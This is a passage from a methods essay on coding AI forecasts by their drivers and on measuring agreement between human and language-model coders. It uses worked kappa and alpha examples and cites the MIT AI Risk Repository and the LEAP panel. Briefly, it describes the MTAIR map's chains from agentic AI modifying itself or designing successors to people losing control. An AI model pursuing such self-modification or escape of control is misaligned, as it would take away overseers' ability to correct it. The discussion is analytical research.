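| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning hits fundamental limits | Not given | Too early to ask | 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Technical progress may be fast | Slow, because of barriers to deployment | May run ahead of the economy inside the laboratories | 2040s or later, for economic transformation |

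Separate columns make it clear that the sceptical paradigm shift advocate has no stated view on diffusion and that the economic sceptic's date is for a different target from the others. Both points are easy to miss in prose. Because the targets differ, ranking the four positions by the last column would be misleading.

The positions themselves make poor codes. Sarma and colleagues describe two views on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff, which allow twelve combinations, and they acknowledge that real experts often hold mixtures. A coder can preserve these mixtures by recording each forecaster's answer to each crux instead of assigning the forecaster to the nearest position.

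A coder can take finer columns from models. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of AI takeoff with the funder Open Philanthropy. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, its parameters include the rate at which AI can substitute for human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and gains in training efficiency. A coder can enter numbers for all of these. The rate and ceiling of research automation dominate the model's output, which gives some guidance on which columns matter. That guidance holds only within the model, because a driver that Davidson left out cannot affect the output, however important it may be in the world.

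Scenario writers tend to choose variables about power and control instead. Sarma and colleagues point to a 2025 RAND paper by Matt Chessen and Swaptik Chowdhury that compares AGI futures on dimensions including takeoff speed, centralisation of ownership and "governance primacy". Ownership of AI is not among the three cruxes or the parameters that Sarma and colleagues list for Davidson's model.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) has the most detailed scheme for arguments about catastrophic risk. It maps the hypotheses and disagreements in that debate and the relationships between them, drawing on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, a literature review and discussions with experts. The map runs from inputs such as hardware progress, through routes to high-level machine intelligence and the speed of later improvement, to ways in which people might lose control.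 In one chain, whether advanced AI will act as an agent with goals affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors, which affects how fast takeoff could be and therefore the chance of catastrophe. A coder could use such a map to record the step in a chain at which a forecaster stops agreeing, which a flat list of drivers can't show.

### How the AI Risk Repository built its categories

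The MIT AI Risk Repository is the closest large example of a coding scheme for a scattered literature about AI. Slattery and colleagues report 1,725 risks from 74 documents in the March 2026 edition of their paper. The entries are categories of risk, such as "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", and have no date or probability, so a forecast coder can borrow the repository's method but not its fields.

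The documents used words inconsistently. "Privacy", for instance, could mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that governments use AI to watch people. Slattery and colleagues therefore copied all the risks in their original wording before classifying any. They then picked a published taxonomy, coded risks with it, looked for themes among the risks that did not fit, revised the categories and coded again.

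To classify causes, they started from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, which was simple, clearly defined and often cited. Yampolskiy sorted dangers by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. The cause could be external, meaning that people made the AI dangerous on purpose or by mistake, or that its environment did so. Or it could be internal to the AI. After three rounds of revision, Slattery and colleagues had three variables:

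- *Entity*: a human, an AI system, or other
- *Intent*: intentional, unintentional, or other
- *Timing*: before deployment, after deployment, or other

The main change was to split "cause" into two fields, entity and intent. In Yampolskiy's version, "on purpose" and "by mistake" apply only to external causes. With separate fields, a coder can also distinguish harm an AI system causes as an expected result of pursuing a goal from harm it causes unexpectedly.

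To classify harms, the team started from a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas of risk from language models. The risks that most often did not fit involved the safety and limitations of AI systems, attacks on their security, and competition between developers or other governance failures. The finished version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Slattery and colleagues wanted a single frame of reference but ended up with two taxonomies, because some of their sources classified risks by how they arise and others by the damage they do, and neither set of categories worked for both. They could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks by cause and 1,506 by domain. Many of the rest gave too little information or did not describe a risk, such as an entry that read only "Governance - Regulation". Coding forecasts requires a similar separation between targets and drivers.

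The Repository also shows why extending the starting framework matters. On average, the source frameworks covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covered 20. A team that used a typical one unchanged would have had no codes for about two-thirds of the subdomains.

One of its rules is that coders put each risk in the single most relevant domain, even when the risk could belong to several. This rule would suit forecasts badly. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could count as misinformation or as misuse, and the domain it isn't put in looks slightly less discussed than it is. In a coverage table, a coder can instead record every driver that a forecaster uses.

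### One passage under two schemes

Sarma and colleagues write that another "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls, remains plausible. They list five drivers that could cause one: "technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, credit tightening, public backlash, or regulatory intervention". The list is a good test of a coding scheme because it packs several drivers into a few words.

The table codes the passage twice, once using the three cruxes and once using the three parameters given for Davidson's model plus hardware investment. Sarma and colleagues list hardware investment among the trends that compute-based models project from.

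| Driver in the passage | Under the three cruxes | Under the compute-based scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Capability | Partly, as slower gains in training efficiency |
| Compute bottlenecks | No clear place before human-level AI | Hardware costs |
| Credit tightening | No place | Hardware investment |
| Public backlash | Diffusion, on a loose reading | No place |
| Regulatory intervention | Diffusion, on a loose reading | No place |

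Coding the passage by the cruxes leaves out credit tightening, and coding it by the compute-based scheme leaves out backlash and regulation, though neither coder has made a mistake. A reader who saw only the compute-based table would conclude that the passage is about money and hardware, while one who saw only the cruxes would think it was about technical limits and public resistance.

Loose readings are a subtler problem. The diffusion crux covers what happens after AI reaches AGI level, but in this passage public backlash helps stop AI from getting there. A coder who enters the backlash under diffusion keeps the driver in the table but changes its effect from halting development to slowing adoption. A strict coder would leave it out. The codebook needs a rule for this case, and adding a variable for political limits on development is better than either choice.

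Compute is missing from the cruxes for a similar reason. The capability crux is about what more compute would achieve, assuming it is available. Sarma and colleagues mention hardware limits under takeoff, but only as a brake on progress beyond human level. This fits their assumption of continued investment and scaling. Leaving compute out is reasonable for their purpose of explaining why forecasters disagree, because a factor that all forecasters hold fixed cannot explain a disagreement. But a coding scheme for finding neglected variables most needs columns for those fixed factors.

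Armstrong and Sotala's scheme would preserve none of the five. Their coder would enter the passage as a scenario and move on.

### How finely to split a driver

Sarma and colleagues' capability crux combines two questions: whether scaling will keep improving AI, and whether the improvements will add up to general intelligence. A forecaster who expects steady gains that never amount to AGI gets the same code as one who expects the gains to stop. But different evidence would change their minds. For example, a new model that improved on schedule would be evidence against only the second forecast.

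Compute shows what a coarse column can hide in numbers. Effective compute is roughly a product:

effective compute = spending × computing power per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose two forecasters both expect effective compute to grow a hundredfold. One expects spending to grow 25-fold and hardware and algorithms each to become twice as good (25 × 2 × 2). The other expects spending to double, hardware to become twice as good and algorithms to become 25 times as good (2 × 2 × 25). A coder with a single "compute" column would enter the same value for both. But if credit then tightens and spending stays flat, the first forecaster's growth falls to fourfold and the second's only to fiftyfold.

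A driver is worth splitting when its parts could change separately or when they affect different things, as a limit on training and a limit on adoption do. In doubtful cases a coder should split, because merging two columns later is easy, but splitting one means rereading every text. The Repository's domains and subdomains similarly let an analyst count at either level.

Armstrong and Sotala warn that an analyst who keeps uncovering assumptions can turn a prediction into "a hundred page mess of over-detailed special cases". They would stop once most parties to a dispute could agree that the listed assumptions are what they really disagree about. This rule is sensible for disputes but less helpful for drivers that nobody disputes. For those, the designer has to judge whether a distinction could change the forecast.

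Splitting doesn't help if forecasters use one label for different quantities. Sarma and colleagues cite two definitions of takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff slow if this lasts decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could be far too fast to be slow by Bostrom's. The coder should record the quantity and the number, and put the author's term in a separate field.

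### Causes, outcomes and links

A variable such as automated AI research can be a cause in one forecast and an outcome in another, so the coder has to record its role for each forecast instead of fixing it in the codebook. A variable can also have both roles in the same forecast. In Davidson's model, better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI. If the coder could record only one role, the coding would leave out this feedback, which is the main point of the model.

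A coder can record a feedback loop by attaching dates to the variables. AI's ability in one year can be entered as a cause of the pace of research in the next, and that pace as a cause of AI's ability the year after. Without dates, some formats cannot represent a feedback loop. The MTAIR map, for example, is a diagram in which no chain of arrows may return to its starting point.

Coding links means recording which drivers affect which others, as well as which are present. This matters when two forecasters name the same drivers but connect them differently, because a table with only a column for each driver would make their forecasts look alike. For example, both may vary regulation and compute, but one may expect regulation to restrict the supply of chips while the other expects it to delay the use of finished products.

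The work of checking links grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables allow 90 possible links, counting each direction separately, and 24 variables allow 552. Recording only the links that an author states, each with the sentence that states it, is more practical than checking every possible pair.

A codebook also has to define what a link means. An arrow in the MTAIR map means that knowing about one thing should change the probability someone gives to another. Only some of these arrows are causal. For example, a successful test of an AI system might raise someone's estimate that AGI is near without bringing AGI any nearer, so it would be a mistake to list the test as a driver because of that arrow.

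Software may reduce the labour of coding. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), a thesis, presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks. In these diagrams, each claim has a probability that depends on the claims leading to it. AMTAIR first extracts the argument's structure, then adds the probabilities. Extracting the structure is more promising for coding forecasts, because authors often write that one thing leads to another but seldom give a probability for every step. If the software supplies a probability, the coder should label it as an estimate.

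### When to freeze the scheme

A designer should expect to revise the scheme while coding the first texts, so those texts should be as varied as possible. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) works through five cases that have little in common, including the Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field; Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*; and John Searle's Chinese room, a philosophical argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Five forecasts from AI companies that each gave a date would have been easier to code but would have revealed much less about where a scheme fails.

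After the pilot, the designer freezes the list, recodes the pilot texts with the final version and starts on the full set. Otherwise, a designer could create a neglected variable at will by changing the columns after seeing the results. For example, many forecasters may discuss regulation, but hardly any will discuss local planning permission for data centres. Splitting planning permission from regulation at the end would create a nearly empty column that looks like a discovery.

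AI changes too quickly to freeze the list of variables permanently, so later additions need version numbers. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions between August 2024 and December 2025, over which the collection grew from 43 frameworks to 74. When a team adds a variable to a growing collection, it has to code the older texts for that variable or mark them "not coded." If it leaves those cells blank, a later analyst may read them as "absent" and conclude that earlier forecasters ignored something that no coder had looked for.

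A variable's absence from a forecast is weak evidence of neglect if the variable had not yet been defined. METR introduced its time horizon in 2025, so no forecast from 2020 can use it. A column headed "METR time horizon" would make it look as if forecasters had neglected a driver for years and then noticed it. The broader heading "length of task AI can complete" is fairer to older forecasts, because forecasters could have considered task length at any time.

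### The designer's theory

Critics of coding can object that the designer's theory decides the result. Every list of variables reflects someone's idea of how AI develops, and a coder who applies it faithfully will find that idea confirmed. Slattery and colleagues concede that their own method has a version of this problem, because a starting framework acts as a "lens" and the findings may lose touch with the original authors' perspectives. Their taxonomy of harms supports the objection. After more than 1,500 coding decisions, its first six domains still correspond, in the same order, to the six areas that Weidinger and colleagues drew up for language models, and the seventh holds much of what did not fit. The six may have been well chosen, but a team with a different starting point might have ended with quite different domains, and nobody can tell from the finished taxonomy.

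The objection is right that no scheme is neutral, but that doesn't make all schemes equally good. The AI-winter passage contains five drivers whichever scheme a coder uses, so we can check how many of them are recorded under each scheme.

Open codes are the simplest remedy. Whenever a forecaster relies on something outside the list, the coder writes it down in the forecaster's words, and the team reviews these notes for patterns. An "other" category is a weak substitute. In the Repository, 21% of the coded risks have "other" as their entity, which covers both harms that arise from people and AI acting together and harms whose cause the source left unclear. The first kind might justify a new category, but the second only reflects vague writing, so a forecast coder should use separate entries for "outside the scheme" and "unclear".

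Coding the same texts under a second scheme helps more, as the AI-winter passage shows, though it roughly doubles the work. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) describes how a team at MIT, working with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, did this for over 1,000 AI governance documents. The documents came from AGORA, a collection that already had its own thematic categories, and the team coded them by risk, industry sector, stage of the AI lifecycle and several other variables. For forecasts, a second scheme is most useful if its designer disagrees with the designer of the first. An economist who expects slow diffusion and an engineer who models compute will leave out different variables, whereas two schemes from one team may omit the same ones.

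Publishing the rules lets outsiders find the remaining faults, provided they can see the definitions, the earlier versions and the passage behind each cell. Slattery and colleagues put their data online and documented how the taxonomies changed from round to round. They registered their search plan in advance and identify the two exclusion rules they added afterwards. They have not yet tested whether people outside the team would classify risks in the same way, which matters because published rules are useful only to the extent that coders agree when applying them.

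## How far coders agree, human and machine

Researchers usually test a codebook by having two or more coders apply it separately to the same texts and checking how often they agree. Low agreement suggests that the rules are unclear, the texts are ambiguous or a coder is careless. High agreement is harder to interpret, because coders can agree by chance or make the same mistake.

### Coding the same forecasts twice

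In double coding, two people code the same texts without seeing each other's answers. This doubles the work, so many teams double-code only a sample. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had three researchers independently code 60 sets of prompts, a fifth of the total. The researchers judged how clearly people had told an AI system what they wanted and how far they had divided the task into steps.

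Coders often begin with a calibration round, in which they apply the draft codebook to a few texts, compare answers and rewrite any rule they read differently. Clark's "if scaling trends continue" would be a good passage to include because coders could easily disagree about what the condition applies to. The codebook also needs a rule for ideas that come from someone else. In Kewenig and colleagues' codebook, a plan the AI proposed does not count as the user's own unless the user takes it up. A forecast coder could likewise ignore a driver that appears only in a quotation from someone else, unless the forecaster relies on it. After calibration, the team should measure agreement on new texts, because coders who have just discussed a text tend to code it alike.

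The sample that a second coder checks has to be large enough to reveal a problem. For *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (Chochlov, English and Buckley, 2026), Muslim Chochlov extracted data from 30 earlier reviews, and his two co-authors each coded five of those reviews as a check. After a calibration round, they agreed closely enough to treat the rest of his coding as reliable. Five texts are weak support for that conclusion, because a single different answer lowers agreement from 100% to 80%.

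When coders disagree, they can discuss the text until they settle on one code, or a third person can decide. Both methods produce a final code, but agreement calculated afterwards is a poor measure of the codebook. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how sixty language models behave when a user pushes them, agreement among the three human coders was 0.46 before disputes were settled and 0.79 afterwards (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). According to the paper, the later figure largely measures how consistent one person's rulings were. A team should therefore report the earlier figure and keep each coder's original answers alongside the final code.

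### Calculating agreement

Suppose coders A and B read 20 forecasts and judge whether each one mentions electricity supply as a driver. Both say yes for 2 forecasts and both say no for 15. They disagree on the other 3. A alone says yes for 2 of them, and B alone says yes for 1.

*Percent agreement* is the share of forecasts that they code the same way:

P = (2 + 15) / 20 = 85%

This sounds high, but two coders who rarely say yes will agree on most forecasts even if they answer at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that. It compares the observed agreement, P, with the agreement expected by chance, C:

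kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Coder A says yes to 4 of the 20 forecasts (20%) and coder B to 3 (15%). If they had distributed those answers at random, both would say yes 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time and both would say no 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time. C is therefore 71%, and

kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48.

In other words, the coders achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance.

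*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is 3/20, or 0.15. To get the expected disagreement, the analyst puts all 40 answers in one pool, without regard to who gave them, and works out how often two answers drawn at random would differ. The pool holds 7 yes answers and 33 no answers, so the expected disagreement is

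(2 × 7 × 33) / (40 × 39) = 0.296,

and alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.296 = 0.49.

Kappa and alpha are almost equal here, but they suit different projects. Cohen's kappa requires the same two coders to code every text. Alpha works with any number of coders and with gaps in the data, so it is more practical for a large collection coded by several people. Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others when the codes have an order. The five coding states may not have one, since "held fixed" is not simply more than "mentioned". It is safer to treat the states as unordered and calculate alpha separately for each driver, because an average over all drivers can hide one that nobody codes reliably.

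The customary thresholds for alpha, 0.800 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, come from Klaus Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses these cut-offs, rounded to two decimals, to class 46 language models as reliable, tentative or unreliable by their agreement with human coding. Many researchers instead use a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, on which a kappa above 0.41 is "moderate", above 0.61 "substantial" and above 0.81 "almost perfect". The electricity example is "moderate" on their scale but falls below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Both sets of thresholds are conventions, so a reader needs the coefficient and the counts used to calculate it as well as the label.

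### Why rare drivers are the hardest to code

The table compares the electricity example with a driver that about half of the forecasts mention. In both cases, the coders disagree on three forecasts.

| | Rarely mentioned driver | Often mentioned driver |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 9 |
| Both say no | 15 | 8 |
| Only A says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Only B says yes | 1 | 1 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
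| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Alpha | 0.49 | 0.71 |

For the rare driver, at least one coder answered "yes" for five forecasts, and the coders agreed on only two of those. Most of the 85% agreement comes from the 15 shared "no" answers, many of which were probably easy. This is a problem for anyone looking for neglected variables, because that search depends on rarely mentioned drivers.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports on four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Coders agreed on more than 85% of the labels in each set, yet alpha was below 0.45. The coders had no training or pilot round, so a prepared team would probably do better.

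Alpha is also unstable when there are few positive cases. If coder A had noticed the one mention of electricity that only B recorded, alpha would have risen from 0.49, well below Krippendorff's minimum, to 0.70, which is above it. If A had instead missed one of the two mentions that both coders found, alpha would have fallen to 0.24.

Some researchers switch to a coefficient that is less sensitive to uneven categories, such as Gwet's AC1, which Chochlov and colleagues used for one of their variables. AC1 gives 0.79 for the electricity example. There are respectable arguments for AC1, but a team should choose its coefficient before coding starts, because a team that chooses after seeing the results can describe agreement on the same 20 pairs of answers as poor or good.

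A column with a low alpha can still be useful. Coder A found four mentions of electricity and coder B found three, so both would report that few forecasters discuss it. But they can't report with confidence which forecasters do. A claim that economists mention electricity and engineers ignore it would need much better agreement than a claim that hardly anyone mentions it.

Another way to test a rare code is to give the coders more positive cases. Chochlov had screened 683 records for relevance and accepted 37. For the agreement test, the team drew 15 of the accepted records and 15 of the rejected ones. The three authors' agreement on these 30 was 0.86 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more coders. The balanced sample is a better test of whether they understood the criteria the same way, but it doesn't show how well they would agree across the whole set, where accepted records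 were much rarer.

If every coder always gives the same answer, alpha is undefined. For a driver that both coders mark "no" in all 20 forecasts, the observed and expected disagreement are both zero, and alpha depends on dividing one by the other. Chochlov and colleagues ran into this problem when none of them found an application domain in any of the reviews they compared. In a coverage table, it will affect the columns for the drivers that look most neglected. The team can report the raw agreement, but that doesn't show whether the coders would have recognised the driver if it had been there. To find out, the team could slip in a few texts known to discuss it.

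### Language models as coders

A language model can code hundreds of forecasts in the time a person takes to code a few, and researchers have begun to measure how well models code text. None of the studies described here used AI forecasts, so their results are only a guide.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined how 55 papers, mostly on evaluating AI systems, reported agreement between raters. He coded the papers himself, then gave the full texts to three language models, from Nvidia, Google and Alibaba. Each model coded every paper five times without seeing his answers.

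The four raters agreed well on which agreement coefficient a paper reported, if any (alpha 0.83). They agreed much less on three questions that required interpretation, such as whether the coefficient suited the study's design (alphas between 0.37 and 0.54). By Caban's coding, 80% of the papers used an unsuitable measure, reported their measure incompletely or had none, but the four raters' figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. His finding that 26 of the 55 papers reported no chance-corrected measure is more reliable, because it depends only on the first question, on which the raters agreed well.

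Coders can usually read a date or a probability directly from a forecast, but they have to interpret the text to decide whether the forecaster holds investment fixed or never considers it. Caban's evidence suggests that models will code dates and probabilities fairly consistently but will have trouble coding states such as "held fixed" and "never considered".

Caban also asked the models to quote the sentence behind each code. A program then searched the papers for these quotations and could not find 8 to 10% of them. A missing quotation leaves the code without evidence, though the code may still be correct. The Alibaba model broke one of the codebook's rules in 28% of the cases where it applied, while the other two models never broke it.

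In Caban's repeated runs, each model gave the same answer to the question about coefficients 95 to 100% of the time. This shows that the models were stable, but the repeats don't count as extra coders, because a model can misread a passage the same way every time.

Kewenig and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with their three human coders on the same 60 sets of prompts. Each coder rated goal clarity and task decomposition from 0 to 3. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a three-point difference as worse than a one-point difference.

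| Pair | Goal clarity | Task decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Humans 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Humans 1 and 3 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Humans 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Model and human 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Model and human 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Model and human 3 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The model mostly agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other, though its goal clarity ratings would have looked as good as a person's if human 3 had been the only human coder. The estimates are also imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for agreement between the model and human 1 on task decomposition runs from 0.06 to 0.58. The agreement figures come from a slightly different task than the main analysis, for which the researchers then had the model score every set of prompts on a more finely graded version of the codebook.

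The best published figures come from a study that measured agreement only among models. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to analyse what 860 Microsoft developers wanted from AI. The three models independently proposed themes, and one of them merged the lists. Two researchers then checked every theme against the answers cited for it and revised the codebook until they agreed. All three models then coded every answer, and a theme counted as present if at least two of them found it. Alpha ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the themes, with a mean of 0.94.

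Several things may explain why these figures are so much higher than Caban's. Survey answers are short, while Caban's models had to find the evidence in a whole paper. Choudhuri and colleagues also refined, merged or dropped themes on which the models agreed poorly. That makes sense for producing a clear list of themes, but it would harm a search for neglected variables, because rare drivers tend to have low alphas and would be removed first. The 0.94 measures only how far the models agreed with each other. Two researchers spot-checked the codes against the models' stated reasons, which can catch bad reasoning but is a weaker test than coding the answers without seeing the models' work.

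### Why agreement between models is not accuracy

Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the coders tend to make different mistakes. Choudhuri and colleagues chose models from three companies because models from one company may share training data and therefore errors. This precaution is worth copying, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often than that, and agreement was higher still between models that shared characteristics or were both highly accurate.

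Voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14% of them.

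Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%). A coverage table of 100 forecasts and 30 drivers also has 3,000 cells. If models made shared mistakes at the same rate there, 172 cells would be wrong, and a team that reviewed only the disagreements would not check them.

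Both of these studies tested what models know, whereas a coder has the text at hand, so the rates may not apply to coding. But similar problems arise when models judge material in front of them. Caban cites a 2026 study by Gurram in which a single model's verdicts on AI agents agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.57, while a panel of three models reached 0.43. The two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.84.

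Models have probably been trained on a lot of text about chips, investment and regulation. If a forecaster never mentions investment, several models may make the same mistake of coding it as held fixed, because other forecasters hold it fixed. The coverage table would then list a deliberate assumption that the forecaster never made.

### Checking a model's codes

A team can check a model's coding without repeating all of it. Codes of "absent" need a different check from codes that record a finding, because they have no passage to inspect.

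For every code other than "absent", the model should quote the passage it relied on and give its location. The team should also save the exact version of the text the model read, since web pages change.

A program looks for the quoted words in the saved text, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks. A person reviews any code whose quotation the program can't find. The program can also enforce simple rules, for example by flagging a driver coded "varied with numbers" if the quotation has no number.

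**Have a person read a sample of the quotations.** A quotation can be genuine and still not support the code. "Regulation will make no difference" contains the word "regulation", but a forecaster who writes it is not treating regulation as a driver. Chochlov and colleagues had checkers sort extracted entries into three groups: accept, relabel (right quotation, wrong code) and reject (wrong quotation). They then calculated two rates:

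quotation accuracy = (accepted + relabelled) / all checked

code accuracy = accepted / (accepted + relabelled)

If a checker accepts 36 of 40 entries, relabels 3 and rejects 1, quotation accuracy is 39/40, or 98%, and code accuracy is 36/39, or 92%. Low quotation accuracy suggests that the coder is finding the wrong passages, and low code accuracy suggests that the codebook's definitions are unclear. In Chochlov and colleagues' own check of a human coder, quotation accuracy was 100% and code accuracy was between 95% and 98%.

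The team needs people to code a sample of whole forecasts without seeing the model's answers, because a checker who reads only the quotations that a model supplies will never see a passage that the model missed. When a person and the model differ, the person isn't always right. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) sets out a fair way to decide, in which an independent expert judges the competing codes without knowing whether they came from a person or a model.

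A keyword search is an easy check to add. A program can list every forecast coded "absent" for electricity that contains "power", "grid" or "megawatt". The same kind of search can check human coding. In Caban's project, a word search found a paper that reported an agreement coefficient, although he had recorded none in his first pass.

Error rates for "present" and "absent" should be reported separately. Chochlov and colleagues did this when they used GPT-4o to screen 2,769 papers for relevance. The model marked 31 as relevant, and Chochlov confirmed 24 of them, so 23% of its positive answers were wrong. He found no mistakes in the 69 excluded papers he checked, a difference that the overall kappa of 0.83 does not show.

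The researchers found no mistakes in the 69 excluded papers they checked, but they calculate that up to 4.25% of all excluded papers could still have been relevant. The model excluded 2,738 papers, so it could have missed as many as 116 relevant ones, compared with the 24 it found. The true number missed may well be close to zero, but a sample of 69 is too small to establish that.

The same arithmetic can change how neglected a driver appears. Suppose a model codes 200 forecasts and marks local planning permission as present in 10 and absent in 190. A person checks all 10 and confirms 7. The person also checks 60 of the 190, chosen at random, and finds that 3 do mention planning permission. That is an error rate of 30% for "present" and only 5% for "absent", but the smaller rate applies to far more forecasts:

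- Confirmed mentions: 7
- Estimated missed mentions: 190 × 3/60 = 9.5
- Estimated total: about 16 or 17, instead of the 10 in the table

With only 60 checks, the estimate is rough. The person has found 10 mentions, so the true total is at least 10 and could plausibly be as high as 30. Narrowing that range takes a lot of reading. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the "absent" codes in a large collection are wrong, a person would have to check about 300 of them and find no mistakes.

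## Coding the reasons forecasters give

A survey forecast is often only a number, so a coder has nothing to enter in the columns for drivers. Two economists may both expect the US economy to grow by 2% in 2030, one because she thinks AI will disappoint and the other because he thinks AI will make up for a shrinking workforce. To tell them apart, a coder needs their rationales, the written reasons for their numbers. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, a forum post promoting the forecasting system FutureSearch, argues that these reasons are often worth more than the forecasts and that forecasters' habits and incentives waste most of their value.

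### How LEAP collects reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting rationales about AI through its panel, LEAP, since June 2025. It plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years, asking five or six questions each time. For every question, panellists enter a forecast and explain it in plain text. The first three surveys covered AI progress in general, AI in science, and the adoption and social effects of AI.

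Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of those surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also took part. The researchers looked for experts whom policymakers would likely consult, using sources such as citation counts, conference papers and think tank staff lists. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about risks from AI, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. Reweighting the answers to match the invited group barely changed the medians. A coder who counts arguments should apply the same weights, or arguments popular in that movement may look more widespread than they are.

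The institute pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and awards prizes for accuracy and for the best rationales. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Panellists wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three surveys, but most of those words came from the public. Experts wrote over 460,000, an average of 92 per rationale, and experts and superforecasters together wrote over 600,000. (In one place the paper gives the 600,000 for the first survey alone, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

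LEAP is in many ways a follow-up to the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts worked in teams to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. For each question, the organisers summarised the teams' written arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress up to 2025. Debate also generally failed to settle their disagreements, so Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP without teams or discussion.

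This makes LEAP's rationales easier to count. In a team, one persuasive member can put the same argument into everyone's rationale, and a coder may then mistake it for several independent reasons. But teams also have an advantage, because a forecaster who leaves out a driver after hearing teammates argue about it has at least had the chance to consider it.

### Reasons behind high and low forecasts

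Murphy and colleagues compared the rationales of high and low forecasters on each question and described the reasons common in each group, with quotations. In the main text, they give frequencies in words such as "many" and "a significant minority" rather than counts, and don't state where they drew the line between high and low. Human judges and language models score the rationales for the prizes. The institute keeps the scoring criteria private so that panellists can't tailor their rationales to them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking what kind of reasoning the prizes encourage.

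Experts who expected AI in general to progress rapidly often extended recent trends in model size, data and computing power. Many also thought that AI would speed up its own development. Those who expected slow progress often mentioned energy, the cost of compute and a shortage of good training data, or argued that large language models would have to be replaced by a different design.

Other reasons were specific to one question. On self-driving taxi use, high forecasters pointed to the rapid growth of the operator Waymo, while low forecasters argued that companies have to adapt the technology to each city, sometimes junction by junction. On AI companionship, high forecasters wrote about loneliness and low forecasters about people's preference for human company.

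The most detailed analysis concerns the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved one of these seven famous problems by the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 60% chance, but a quarter of experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Some of their reasons concerned AI's abilities. Experts with high forecasts cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and those with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, while the prize problems need new concepts.

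Other reasons concerned how the question would resolve rather than mathematical ability. High forecasters tended to count any meaningful speeding-up of human research as "substantial help", while low forecasters tended to read the phrase more strictly. One low forecaster pointed out that the resolution criteria required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". Many low forecasters also noted that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of the prize, which they thought made the question's earlier dates, 2027 and 2030, almost impossible. A coder should record these points under the target and its test, because recording them under drivers would make a disagreement about the question look like a disagreement about AI.

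### Later waves of the panel

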